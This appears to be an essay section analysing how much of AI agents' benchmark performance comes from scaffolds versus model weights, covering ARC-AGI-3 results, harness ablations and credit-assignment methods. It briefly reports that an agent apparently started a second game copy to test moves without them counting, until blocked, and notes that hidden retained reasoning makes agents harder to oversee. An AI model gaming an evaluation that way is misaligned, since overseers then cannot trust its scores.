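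Two 2025 papers study single-answer problems such as mathematics. *The Invisible Leash* concludes that the usual training mostly preserves the range of solutions a model could already find. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* argues that this range can shrink at some stages of training and expand at others.

For agents, Zhai and colleagues report that GRPO enlarges the range of questions a model can solve. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, the trained model solved five that the untrained model had failed in all 64 attempts, and lost one that the untrained model had solved. This is weak evidence, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would arise by chance about 22 percent of the time, and a model with a 1 percent chance of solving a question on each attempt would fail all 64 more often than not. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain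 to training shifting the model towards strategies it already had. A version trained with an extra reward for finding new combinations of texts gained four questions and lost three.

The evidence for SGE is stronger. Before SGE training, the model solved 69 percent of the programming problems used for training at least once in 2,048 attempts, and doubling the attempts no longer helped. After training, it solved 73 percent on average with a single attempt, while the best competing method reached 64 percent. SGE-trained models also solved more of the household tasks with a single attempt than the original model could with repeated attempts, but not in the other two environments. A model with 600 million parameters barely benefited, so the method depends on the model having learned to propose sensible strategies in pretraining.

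The two explanations may be partly compatible. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* that a trained agent's individual actions were still fairly plausible under the model before this training, while whole successful runs became far more likely. Suppose a task needs 20 correct moves in a row, and training raises the chance of each from 50 to 90 percent. The chance of completing the whole sequence then rises from about one in a million to 12 percent. In this example, the moves came from pretraining, and later training made the full sequence common enough to be useful. Under either explanation, the choices now come from the model's weights, but none of these experiments shows whether the model makes them by searching internally, as a mesa-optimizer would.

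Zhu and colleagues also found that, from the same position, the trained model chose a better action than the untrained one in only 46.8 percent of cases on a programming task and 42.8 percent on a grid game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those figures rose to 67.3 and 65.7 percent. Much of what these agents had learned was how to recover from mistakes, which takes extra turns. When the researchers allowed fewer turns, the trained models' advantage shrank, and on some tasks it reversed, so the benefit of training still depended on a stopping rule in the scaffold.

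## 2026: The same models under different scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

Voyager's results were hard to interpret because GPT-4 already knew Minecraft, and the studies that trained models to explore mostly used small worlds. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 newly invented video games. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. Between March and November, the best official score on the hidden games rose from 0.5 to 100 percent. The models improved a great deal in that time, but the scaffolds also changed, and the same model often scored very differently under different scaffolds.

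### Games that no guide covers

At each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It replies with one of up to five keys, an undo command or a click on a cell. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

The benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), describes how the designers tried to make knowledge of other games useless. The games contain no words, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only a few basic expectations, for example that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. The designers also avoided making games that resembled existing video games or each other. In practice, they considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half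 as long as two separate solutions combined.

Acting at random doesn't get far either. The designers tested random play for up to a million steps and required that it never complete a level after the first. The agent also can't reload a saved position the way Go-Explore did. It can restart the current level and, in some games, undo a move, but both count as actions.

The games come in three sets. The 25 public games are for demonstration and are easier than the rest. ARC Prize uses another 55 semi-private games to test models through the developers' online services. The last 55 are fully private and reserved for a competition. Scores on public and hidden games are not comparable, and a model released after March 2026 may have seen the public games in training.

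Keeping games secret stops a model from memorising them, but a developer could still train a model on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes that this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which were static puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used those puzzles' standard mapping from numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. High scores on the hidden games are therefore good evidence that a model is not recalling a particular game, but weaker evidence that it has not practised on similar ones.

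### What the score counts

The score for a level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2)/15, or 20 percent. An agent that finishes all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions scores 25 percent. Agents with similar scores can therefore have made very different progress through the game.

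Actions used to work out the rules count the same as actions used to win, so the score rewards efficient exploration. Unlike the measure by Park and colleagues, it can't distinguish between an agent failing to find something and failing to use what it found.

The human baseline also appears to be higher than the average tester's performance. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game if at least two finished it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score about 48 percent on the public games.

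### From under 1 percent to every public level

In 2025, ARC Prize held a preview competition with an early set of games, and it published its lessons on 19 August. Language models did badly. The winning entry scored 12.58 percent with a small neural network that learned during play which actions were likely to change the screen. Programs that built a graph of the states they had visited, similar to Go-Explore's archive, also beat the language models.

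Language models did no better when the full benchmark appeared in March 2026. On the semi-private games, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The official scaffold did little more than pass screens and replies back and forth. Its prompt was five short sentences, ending with "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn."

ARC Prize kept the scaffold this plain because it wanted to measure the model, not the skill of the scaffold's designers. Early tests had shown that elaborate scaffolds could be misleading. Researchers had designed some while looking at three public games, then tried them on the other public games. One of them, the Duke harness, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game, bp35, the model scored 0 with or without it.

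ARC Prize then studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both models still scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors, ARC-AGI-3 analysis*. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises three kinds of error. The models noticed what an action did in one place but didn't work out the general rule. They sometimes mistook the game for a familiar one it resembled, much as the models in *Semantic Bandits* relied on misleading names. They also sometimes completed an early level without learning anything they could use on the next.

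In July the picture changed quickly. The table keeps the two sets of games apart.

| Month (2026) | Model | Scaffold | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Semi-private | 7.78% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | Public | 13.33% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.35% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | Semi-private | 30.16% |
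| August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's | Public | Every level completed |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a scaffold called Schema. It has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema reached 98.98 percent. Zeng and colleagues reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better score, which raised the reported results.

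In the NVIDIA result, the 30 percent score comes from the hidden games and the perfect record from the easier public ones, so the scaffold's effect was probably smaller than the gap between them. The result nonetheless circulated as a jump from one to the other, including in TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-5.6 Sol gives a cleaner comparison because both of its scores come from the same public games. It scored 13 percent with the official scaffold and 95 percent with Schema.

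### Four versions of one coding agent

Schema changes many things at once, so its score can't be used to tell which of them helped. Rodionov had built an agent with similar components and tested which of them helped.

The central part is an executable world model, a program the agent writes to predict how the game will respond to each action. Every move in the real game counts against the agent, which makes playing it a control problem in Demski's sense. With an accurate simulator, the agent could in principle test many sequences of moves without any of them counting, then play only the best one, which turns part of the problem into selection. During early development, an agent apparently got the same benefit by starting a second copy of the game and trying moves there, where they didn't count. Rodionov then blocked second copies.

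The ablation compares four variants, each of which adds something to the one before:

1. The textual variant has to keep a written description of how the game works.
2. The executable variant also has to keep a program that simulates the game and plans moves.
3. The simplification variant also gets regular prompts to replace special cases in its program with general rules.
4. The verification variant also gets templates and checking programs. These replay every recorded attempt in the simulator and compare the predicted screens with the real ones, cell by cell.

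All four variants use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with access to files and Python. A simple controller restarts lost levels and prompts the agent to continue, but contains no strategy for playing. Rodionov ran every variant once on each of the 25 public games, with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. These are the average scores in percent.

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
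|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

On average across the variants, replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 added about 24 points, and raising the effort added about 14. The best and worst variants differed by 5 to 14 points, depending on the model and effort. So the newer model usually made more difference than the additions to the scaffold.

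Requiring an executable model had mixed effects. With GPT-5.5, it lowered the score at both effort levels, presumably because writing and maintaining the simulator took effort away from playing the game. Simplification helped in three of the four settings. The variant with verification scored highest in every setting, but with GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort it scored only 2.3 points more than the textual variant and used more than three times as many price-weighted tokens.

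A difference of 2.3 points is also too small to trust, because each game had only one run, and one bad run can move an average over 25 games by almost 4 points. On one public game, the verification variant scored 4.76 in that setting but between 47 and 100 in the other three. Rodionov attributes the low score to the agent getting stuck on a wrong idea.

Rodionov then tested the first and last variants with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a slightly improved scaffold. At extra-high effort, the textual variant scored 92.3 and left five of the 183 levels unfinished, while the verification variant scored 99.0 and finished all of them. At maximum effort, the textual variant also finished every level, scoring 96.0 with 10,111 actions, and the verification variant scored 98.8 with 7,758 actions. The human baseline was 17,135 actions.

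The completed levels included those of bp35, a game on which Claude Opus 4.6 had scored zero with the Duke harness. In the main study, GPT-5.4 had scored about 1 percent or less on the textual variant of the game. A strong enough model needed no special scaffold, though GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the public games and may have been trained on material about them. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers from the agent, but a model could still recognise a game from its screens.

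The ablation doesn't show how much the scaffold as a whole contributed, because even the textual variant was capable. GPT-5.5 scored 72.5 percent with that variant, while OpenAI gives its official score as 0.4 percent. The public games are easier, but they explain only part of the difference, judging by GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the official set. Something that all four variants shared must have helped a great deal. All four had access to Python and files, and each normally kept a single conversation going from the first move of a game to the last.

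### What the official scaffold threw away

Two weeks after Rodionov's last run, OpenAI explained its own low scores in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The article begins with the puzzle that GPT-5.6 Sol could hardly play the benchmark's simple games, though it had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game.

Part of the cause was that the official scaffold deleted the model's reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each reply, and the scaffold kept only the reply. At every move the model could see its past actions and a few short notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

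The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell only about 42 screens fit. Nine levels of the public games have human baselines of 300 actions or more, and the highest is 578. On such a level, the scaffold would drop the record of the model's first experiments long before the model could finish.

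OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which condenses a long history into a shorter one. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about one sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't give separate scores for the two changes. It had an obvious interest in the result, but it uses the same settings in its own products. It is also plausible that keeping more of the history helps, since GPT-4 did much worse on Intelligent Go-Explore's arithmetic puzzles without its list of earlier attempts.

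GPT-5.6 Sol lacked more than memory, though. At maximum effort, it scored 38 percent on the public games with OpenAI's two settings and 96 percent in Rodionov's textual variant, where the additional help included Python, files and prompts to analyse each failed attempt. A looser limit on actions may also have helped. The official rules stop an agent after five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so it also forfeits all the later, more valuable levels. Rodionov allowed 1,500 actions per level. In one run, which Rodionov excluded because a computer restart had interrupted the batch, the agent took 1,008 actions to solve the first level of a game, which had a baseline of 61. The official limit would have stopped it after about 305.

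### GPT-6 Astra under two scaffolds

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September 2026. This time ARC Prize ran the comparison itself, on the semi-private games, and published it in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness is the plain official scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long histories. Scores are in percent.

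| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The usually quoted figures, 62.7 and 99.9, are the best in each column and come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, the gap is 36 points, and the higher-scoring runs also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000.

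Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW admits it did the same and points out that the two models had different scaffolds. With the Standard harness for both, Sol scores 7.8 percent and Astra 62.7 percent.

Effort makes a large difference in the first column and almost none in the second. A model that keeps its earlier conclusions has less to work out at each move than one that has to analyze the game from scratch, so extra reasoning helps it less.

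This explanation fits an odd result in the first column, where Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain why. Perhaps a model without private reasoning does more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. Other differences between the settings could have the same effect, so this would be worth testing.

Neither scaffold has much influence on where the agent explores:

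| Decision point | What happens | Source of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The prompt contains only the instruction to win, and the model has to infer what winning means | Weights |
| State to return to | Play continues from the current screen unless the model pays for an undo or a restart | Human, by design, and weights |
| Action | The model names a key or a cell | Weights |
| What to store | The model writes its notes and reasoning, and the code keeps the notes or keeps both | Weights, with a rule that people wrote |
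| When to stop | The run ends when the game does, or at the limit on actions | Human, with the code keeping count |

The two versions differ only in the fourth row. The Provider Adapter keeps what the model has already written, or a condensed form of it. It contains no strategy for the games and no list of untried actions, and it does not draw a state from an archive.

### Did the scaffold do it?

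TNW's headline attributes the score to the scaffold, not the model. The strongest evidence is the last row of the table, where Astra scored 96.7 percent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off, 34 points more than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The weights were identical, so the surrounding software caused the difference.

But this describes the software's behavior poorly. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. It must have chosen its experiments well, and nothing in the adapter could have chosen them for it. The model's weights directed the exploration, using a history that the model itself had largely written.

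More accurately, the scaffold stopped discarding the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning in view, so the Standard harness, which removes it between moves, tests them under conditions they were not trained for. The people who set the baseline did not have this handicap, because they could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

ARC Prize has a reasonable defence of the Standard harness. The harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game, it treats every developer's model alike, and a truly general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. Astra's notes were good, with a compact notation it invented for the positions of objects and the order of planned moves, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one mechanism. But it scored far lower with those notes than with its full reasoning, so the Standard harness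 measures skill at writing notes to oneself as well as exploring.

A high score requires a strong model as well as retained memory. In OpenAI's July test, GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two settings and reached 38.3 percent on the easier public games. Astra reached 98.6 percent on the hidden games at the same effort level. Newer weights made a large difference with either scaffold, but how much of the improvement to credit to the weights and how much to the scaffold depends on which scaffold is treated as the baseline.

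This kind of memory may not count as a "scaffold" for long. In April, *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that developers would build the best general ideas from outside scaffolds into their own services. That had already happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and became part of OpenAI's o1. Retained reasoning is now a standard feature that any customer can switch on. But outsiders, including ARC Prize, can't read what it preserves, which makes such an agent harder to oversee.

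### When the model builds its own machinery

Schema and Rodionov's later variants require the model to write a simulator. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that lets the model decide whether to write one. PRO-LONG provides a place to run code and keeps a record of the game outside the prompt.

Astra wrote a new set of tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes. It then added programs for combat and for predicting how patrols would move, followed by one that checked its predictions against the actual screen. This is close to the procedure that Schema imposes, though the model was not given the same instructions.

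The moves then come from a search in ordinary code, which a person can read. But the model wrote that code during the game, whereas programmers wrote Go-Explore's selection formula beforehand, so the code isn't part of the scaffold in the same way. As ARC Prize notes, people who played the games had no code interpreter, so results with PRO-LONG can't be compared fairly with theirs.

Keeping a searchable record also seems cheaper than requiring a simulator. *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, a post by the makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, describes a scaffold based on PRO-LONG. It cites research in which retrieving only the relevant parts of a log used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and another specialised scaffold, with similar scores. The post promotes its makers' product, but the finding agrees with that of Rodionov, whose textual variant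 came close to the best scores at about a third of the cost.

### The results of December 2026

By November, several models were near the top of the scale. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of scores, shows 97.46 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in October, 97.72 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-6.2. It also shows 2.82 percent for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 2.55 percent for Inkling 2 Small, both from the same autumn. The list doesn't include the scaffold used for each score, so part of the gap between strong and weak models may come from differences in scaffolds.

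ARC Prize released its results for the year on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news article on the results, gives the scores with the Standard harness. The second column below combines the article's adapter scores with ARC Prize's own figures.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
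| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure for Claude Fable 5.2, from ARC Prize's list, was presumably obtained with an adapter, since the model scored 81.2 percent with the Standard harness. If so, the ranking depends on the scaffold. Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra when each has only its notes and slightly behind when each keeps its reasoning. It may simply write better notes. Only the scores in the first column still separate the models, because those in the second are too close to 100.

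The gap for OpenAI's model narrowed from 37 points to 30 between September and December, so newer weights may be making up for some of the missing memory. Two versions of one model are too few to establish a trend.

In the competition on the fully private games, agents had to run offline on limited hardware, which ruled out the largest commercial models. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, according to Faisal. It had also used The Duck to win an earlier round, which closed on 30 June. ARC Prize describes The Duck as a small open-source language model that plays by writing and running Python. Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place for research papers for giving a model a complete history of what it had seen and done, which it could search with code.

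*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, an agent that ran an open model from the Qwen family on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and scripts it may reuse, and these files remain available when the conversation outgrows the model's context window. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or build a separate network to direct exploration, though one submission switched after six hours to a version of the model that had undergone further reinforcement learning. Frieder credits the high score to many such choices together.

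## 2026: Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

Frieder credits a high competition score to many choices together, and sometimes there is no good way to say how much each one contributed. To run a model with 176 billion parameters on the competition's limited hardware, Frieder compressed it, partly by storing some of its weights in three bits each. Without the compression the agent might not have run at all, so one could credit the compression with the whole score. The same could be true of several other parts of the agent.

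*From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as a model plus a harness, or scaffold, and treats performance as a property of the pair. Because neither part has a score of its own, researchers can only measure how the score changes when they swap one model or scaffold for another. They have four main ways to assign credit from these changes, which can give very different answers for the same system.

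### Four ways to divide a score

A single ablation measures how much worse a particular system performs without one of its parts, and the result depends on what replaces that part. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested the effect of giving agents a ready-made plan for each customer-service task in a simulated shop. Leaving the plan out would also have shortened the prompt, so they gave the comparison agents the same number of words of shuffled text from the shop's policies. The plan raised the success rate by 7.2 percentage points over the shuffled text, with a 90 percent interval from 1.2 to 13.4. Some models gained much more, and one, Kimi, gained almost nothing.

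A crossed design can measure such differences because it runs every model in every scaffold. With an old and a new version of each, there are four scores, and the interaction is

score with both new − score with only the new model − score with only the new scaffold + score with neither

The interaction is zero if the two gains add up. A positive interaction means each change helps more when the other is present. A negative one means the changes partly duplicate each other, or the score has reached its maximum.

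The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members, turns these scores into one number per part. That number is the average rise in the score when the part is added, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. The numbers for all the parts add up to the total gain. With two parts, the method splits the interaction equally between them, which is a convention rather than a finding about the system.

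That convention can hide whether an agent needs both abilities or only one. In the agent that solves 80 mazes only if it chooses both rooms and doors well, each ability has a Shapley value of 40. Each would also have a value of 40 if either ability alone were enough to solve all 80 mazes. The two cases differ in their interaction, which is +80 in the first and −80 in the second.

Shapley values also require a score for every combination of parts, and ten parts have 1,024 combinations. The published results for Intelligent Go-Explore don't cover every combination, so nobody can calculate Shapley values from them.

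Finally, researchers can collect results from many systems and calculate how much of the variance is associated with differences between models, scaffolds or tasks. Each share describes the collection as a whole, and a component that every system has gets no credit, even if it is essential.

### Four scores for GPT-6 Astra

This worked example uses scores from ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games. The two changes are raising the reasoning effort from none to maximum and replacing the Standard harness with the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between moves. Scores are in percent and gains are in percentage points.

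| | No effort | Maximum effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harness | 35.2 | 62.7 | 27.5 |
| Provider Adapter | 96.7 | 98.6 | 1.9 |
| Gain from the adapter | 61.5 | 35.9 | |

The total gain, from 35.2 to 98.6, is 63.4 points. The Shapley value of effort is the average of 27.5 and 1.9, or 14.7 points, and that of the adapter is the average of 61.5 and 35.9, or 48.7 points. The interaction is 98.6 − 62.7 − 96.7 + 35.2 = −25.6, so adding the two gains measured from the starting point would overstate the total by 25.6 points.

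Much of the negative interaction comes from the ceiling at 100 percent, because the adapter alone leaves only 3.3 points to gain. One way to allow for this is to convert each score into odds, score / (100 − score). More effort multiplies the odds by 3.1 with the Standard harness and by 2.4 with the adapter, which is a much smaller difference than 27.5 points against 1.9. (The benchmark scores efficiency as well as success, so odds are only a rough correction.)

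Effort's share of the total gain also depends on the starting effort level. It is 23 percent when starting from no effort, 28 percent from low effort and 8 percent from high effort. The share is larger from low effort than from none because Astra scored lower with low effort in the Standard harness.

All of these runs used the same weights, so the calculation divides credit only between effort and scaffold. Dividing it between weights and scaffold requires two models, each tested in both harnesses on the same games at the same effort. Three of those four runs exist for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. At maximum effort on the hidden games, Sol scored 7.8 percent with the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter. The missing run is Sol with the Provider Adapter. OpenAI got 38.3 percent from Sol with similar settings on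 the easier public games, so the missing score is probably between 7.8 and 38.3 percent. The new weights would then get 58 to 73 of the 91 points gained, and the scaffold 18 to 33.

Comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra gives nearly the opposite result. Their best scores with the Standard harness were 62.7 and 70.3 percent, and with their reasoning preserved they reached 99.9 and 100. The new weights account for about 4 of the 37 points gained, and the scaffold accounts for the other 33. The scaffold's share has risen from at most about a third to nine tenths, mainly because these two models are so similar. How much of ARC-AGI-3 performance comes from the scaffold therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are compared.

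### Coding agents and the 0.3 percent

Studies of coding agents usually find that the scaffold contributes very little to performance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks from real software projects. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

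| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

According to their analysis, the task explains 31.7 percent of the variance in success, the model 2.65 percent, the scaffold 0.29 percent and the interaction 0.36 percent. The remaining 65 percent is variation between individual runs.

The model explains little of the variance, even though Inkling is clearly worse than the other two, because each result is either 1 or 0. With 94 percent of runs successful, the total variance is 0.94 × 0.06, or about 0.057. The three models' average success rates, 96.2, 97.1 and 88.5 percent, have a variance of only about 0.0015, which is 2.6 percent of the total. Differences between easy and hard tasks and between lucky and unlucky runs account for far more of the variance than the eight-point gap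 between models.

If we leave out the task and run-to-run variation, the model accounts for 80 percent of the remaining variation, the scaffold for 9 percent and their interaction for 11 percent. Two studies that put the model's share at 2.7 percent and 80 percent may therefore have much the same results.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran science agents more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying molecules and simulating them. They divided up yet another total, the variance that their statistical model could explain. They attributed 41.4 percent of it to the language model's reasoning ability in each field and 1.5 percent to the scaffold. But they compared only three language models and two scaffolds, and both scaffolds were plain loops in which the model calls tools and reads the results.

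The same study also tested a much stronger form of help, putting part of an earlier successful run into the agent's prompt. One or two successful steps were enough to improve performance in simple workflow tasks, but when the agent had to form and test hypotheses, it improved only if the prompt contained nearly the whole solution. The 1.5 percent is therefore not an upper limit on what a scaffold can contribute, though when the prompt contains nearly the whole solution, most of the search has taken place before the agent starts.

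### A leaderboard cannot separate what nobody crossed

Public leaderboards have far more models and scaffolds than these experiments, but the teams that submit results choose their own combinations. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs on SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 programming tasks, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its central equation is

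log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task

where "pair" is whatever the model and the scaffold do not explain separately. Across all runs, the model accounted for 53 percent of the variance in agents' ability, the scaffold for 38 percent and the pair for 9 percent.

Bulut warns against trusting the 38 percent, because 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold. If one team solves 70 percent of the tasks with model A in scaffold X, and another solves 50 percent with model B in scaffold Y, either the model or the scaffold could be responsible for the whole difference. The software still divides the difference between them, but it does so mostly based on its built-in assumptions.

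Bulut then kept only the 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. The shares became 81 percent for the model, 14 for the scaffold and 5 for the pair. But with so few runs, the scaffold's share could be anywhere from 2 to 39 percent, which doesn't rule out the original 38 percent. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, gives firmer evidence because many more of its models and scaffolds overlap. Its shares were 88 percent for the model, 8 for the scaffold (with an interval of 4 to 14) and 4 for the pair.

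The scaffold's 8 percent share of the variance understates its effect, because variance squares differences. On Terminal-Bench, a scaffold one standard deviation better than average raises the chance of solving a middling task from 50 to about 62 percent, while a model one standard deviation better raises it to about 82 percent. The model's variance is eleven times the scaffold's, but its effect in percentage points is less than three times as large.

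In some cases, the result depends on the particular combination of model and scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53 percent, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o solved only 26 percent of tasks with it, compared with 38 to 39 percent in two other scaffolds. Bulut also points out that none of these effects is causal, since a team with a good scaffold may also pick a better model.

### Success, cost and knowing when to stop

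A scaffold can have little effect on success rates but a large effect on token use. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and most of the differences could be due to chance. But with either model, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest.

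That ratio is probably too high. With one of the models, Goose's figures average about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for an agent that resends its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev say the likely causes of the gap include differences in how scaffolds count tokens and in how much text they send per turn. Dan and colleagues found a smaller gap, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent.

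The scaffold also influenced how agents failed. In OpenHands-SDK, the third scaffold that Vats and Golev tested, the models submitted wrong solutions in 6 and 8 of their 50 attempts. In the other two scaffolds, they never submitted a wrong solution, but more often stopped without committing to an answer or ran out of time. So the scaffold affected when agents stopped, which is one of the five decision points, but the success rate hardly shows this effect.

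In a clearer example, Zhang, Xu and Chen added a checker that reads the end of a finished conversation and can reject the result. The checker can't change whether the task succeeded, so any method that divides up the success rate gives it no credit. Yet it reduced the share of episodes in which the system accepted a wrong result from 57 to 21 percent, though it also rejected 17 percent of correct results.

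### Why the games and the coding tasks disagree

The harness accounts for 86 percent of the variance among the four Astra scores, effort for 8 percent and their interaction for 6 percent. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the scaffold accounts for 0.29 percent. Part of the difference arises because the Astra scores are averages over whole sets of games, so they contain no variation between tasks or single runs.

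The larger reason is the choice of scaffolds. Guo and colleagues list six jobs of a harness: presenting observations, managing the context, running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state and checking results. All the coding scaffolds do the jobs that matter most for programming. Each lets the model run code, read the error messages and try again, and in the study by Dan and colleagues each had room for a million tokens of history. The model can read, search and edit files with just a command line, so the special tools in Pi and OpenCode add mostly convenience. The project's files also preserve the agent's work, whereas a game's screen contains no record of what the agent has tried or concluded.

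The Standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 drops the model's reasoning, which the models rely on. OpenAI reports that it had previously traced low scores on a public benchmark to the same fault in a general-purpose harness. When every scaffold in a comparison supplies the essentials, as Rodionov's four variants did, the choice of model usually matters more than the choice of scaffold in the games, much as it does in the coding tasks.

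How much credit a scaffold gets can also depend on the baseline. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, Zeng and colleagues' scaffold scored 82 points higher than the official scaffold, but only 57 points higher than OpenAI did with its two settings.

### How many decisions the scaffold takes

One can also identify which decisions a scaffold leaves to the model, rather than measure the scaffold's effect on the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) propose a three-level scale for this in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. They developed it on ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page from an unreliable simulated service, removes duplicates and rows of totals, and submits the rest.

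| Level | Scaffold's decisions | Model's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retrying after errors, turning pages, cleaning the data, submitting | Filling in a few fields |
| L1 | Turning pages, writing the final file | Whether to retry or skip after an error |
| L2 | None of these | All of them |

At L0, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold accounted for nearly all of the score, so the benchmark could not distinguish between models. Its scoring program was also faulty. It checked only the form of a submission, so invented records received the same mark as correct ones.

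Zhang, Motaali and colleagues replaced this program with one that compares the submission with the true records:

F₁ = 2 × correct records / (submitted records + true records)

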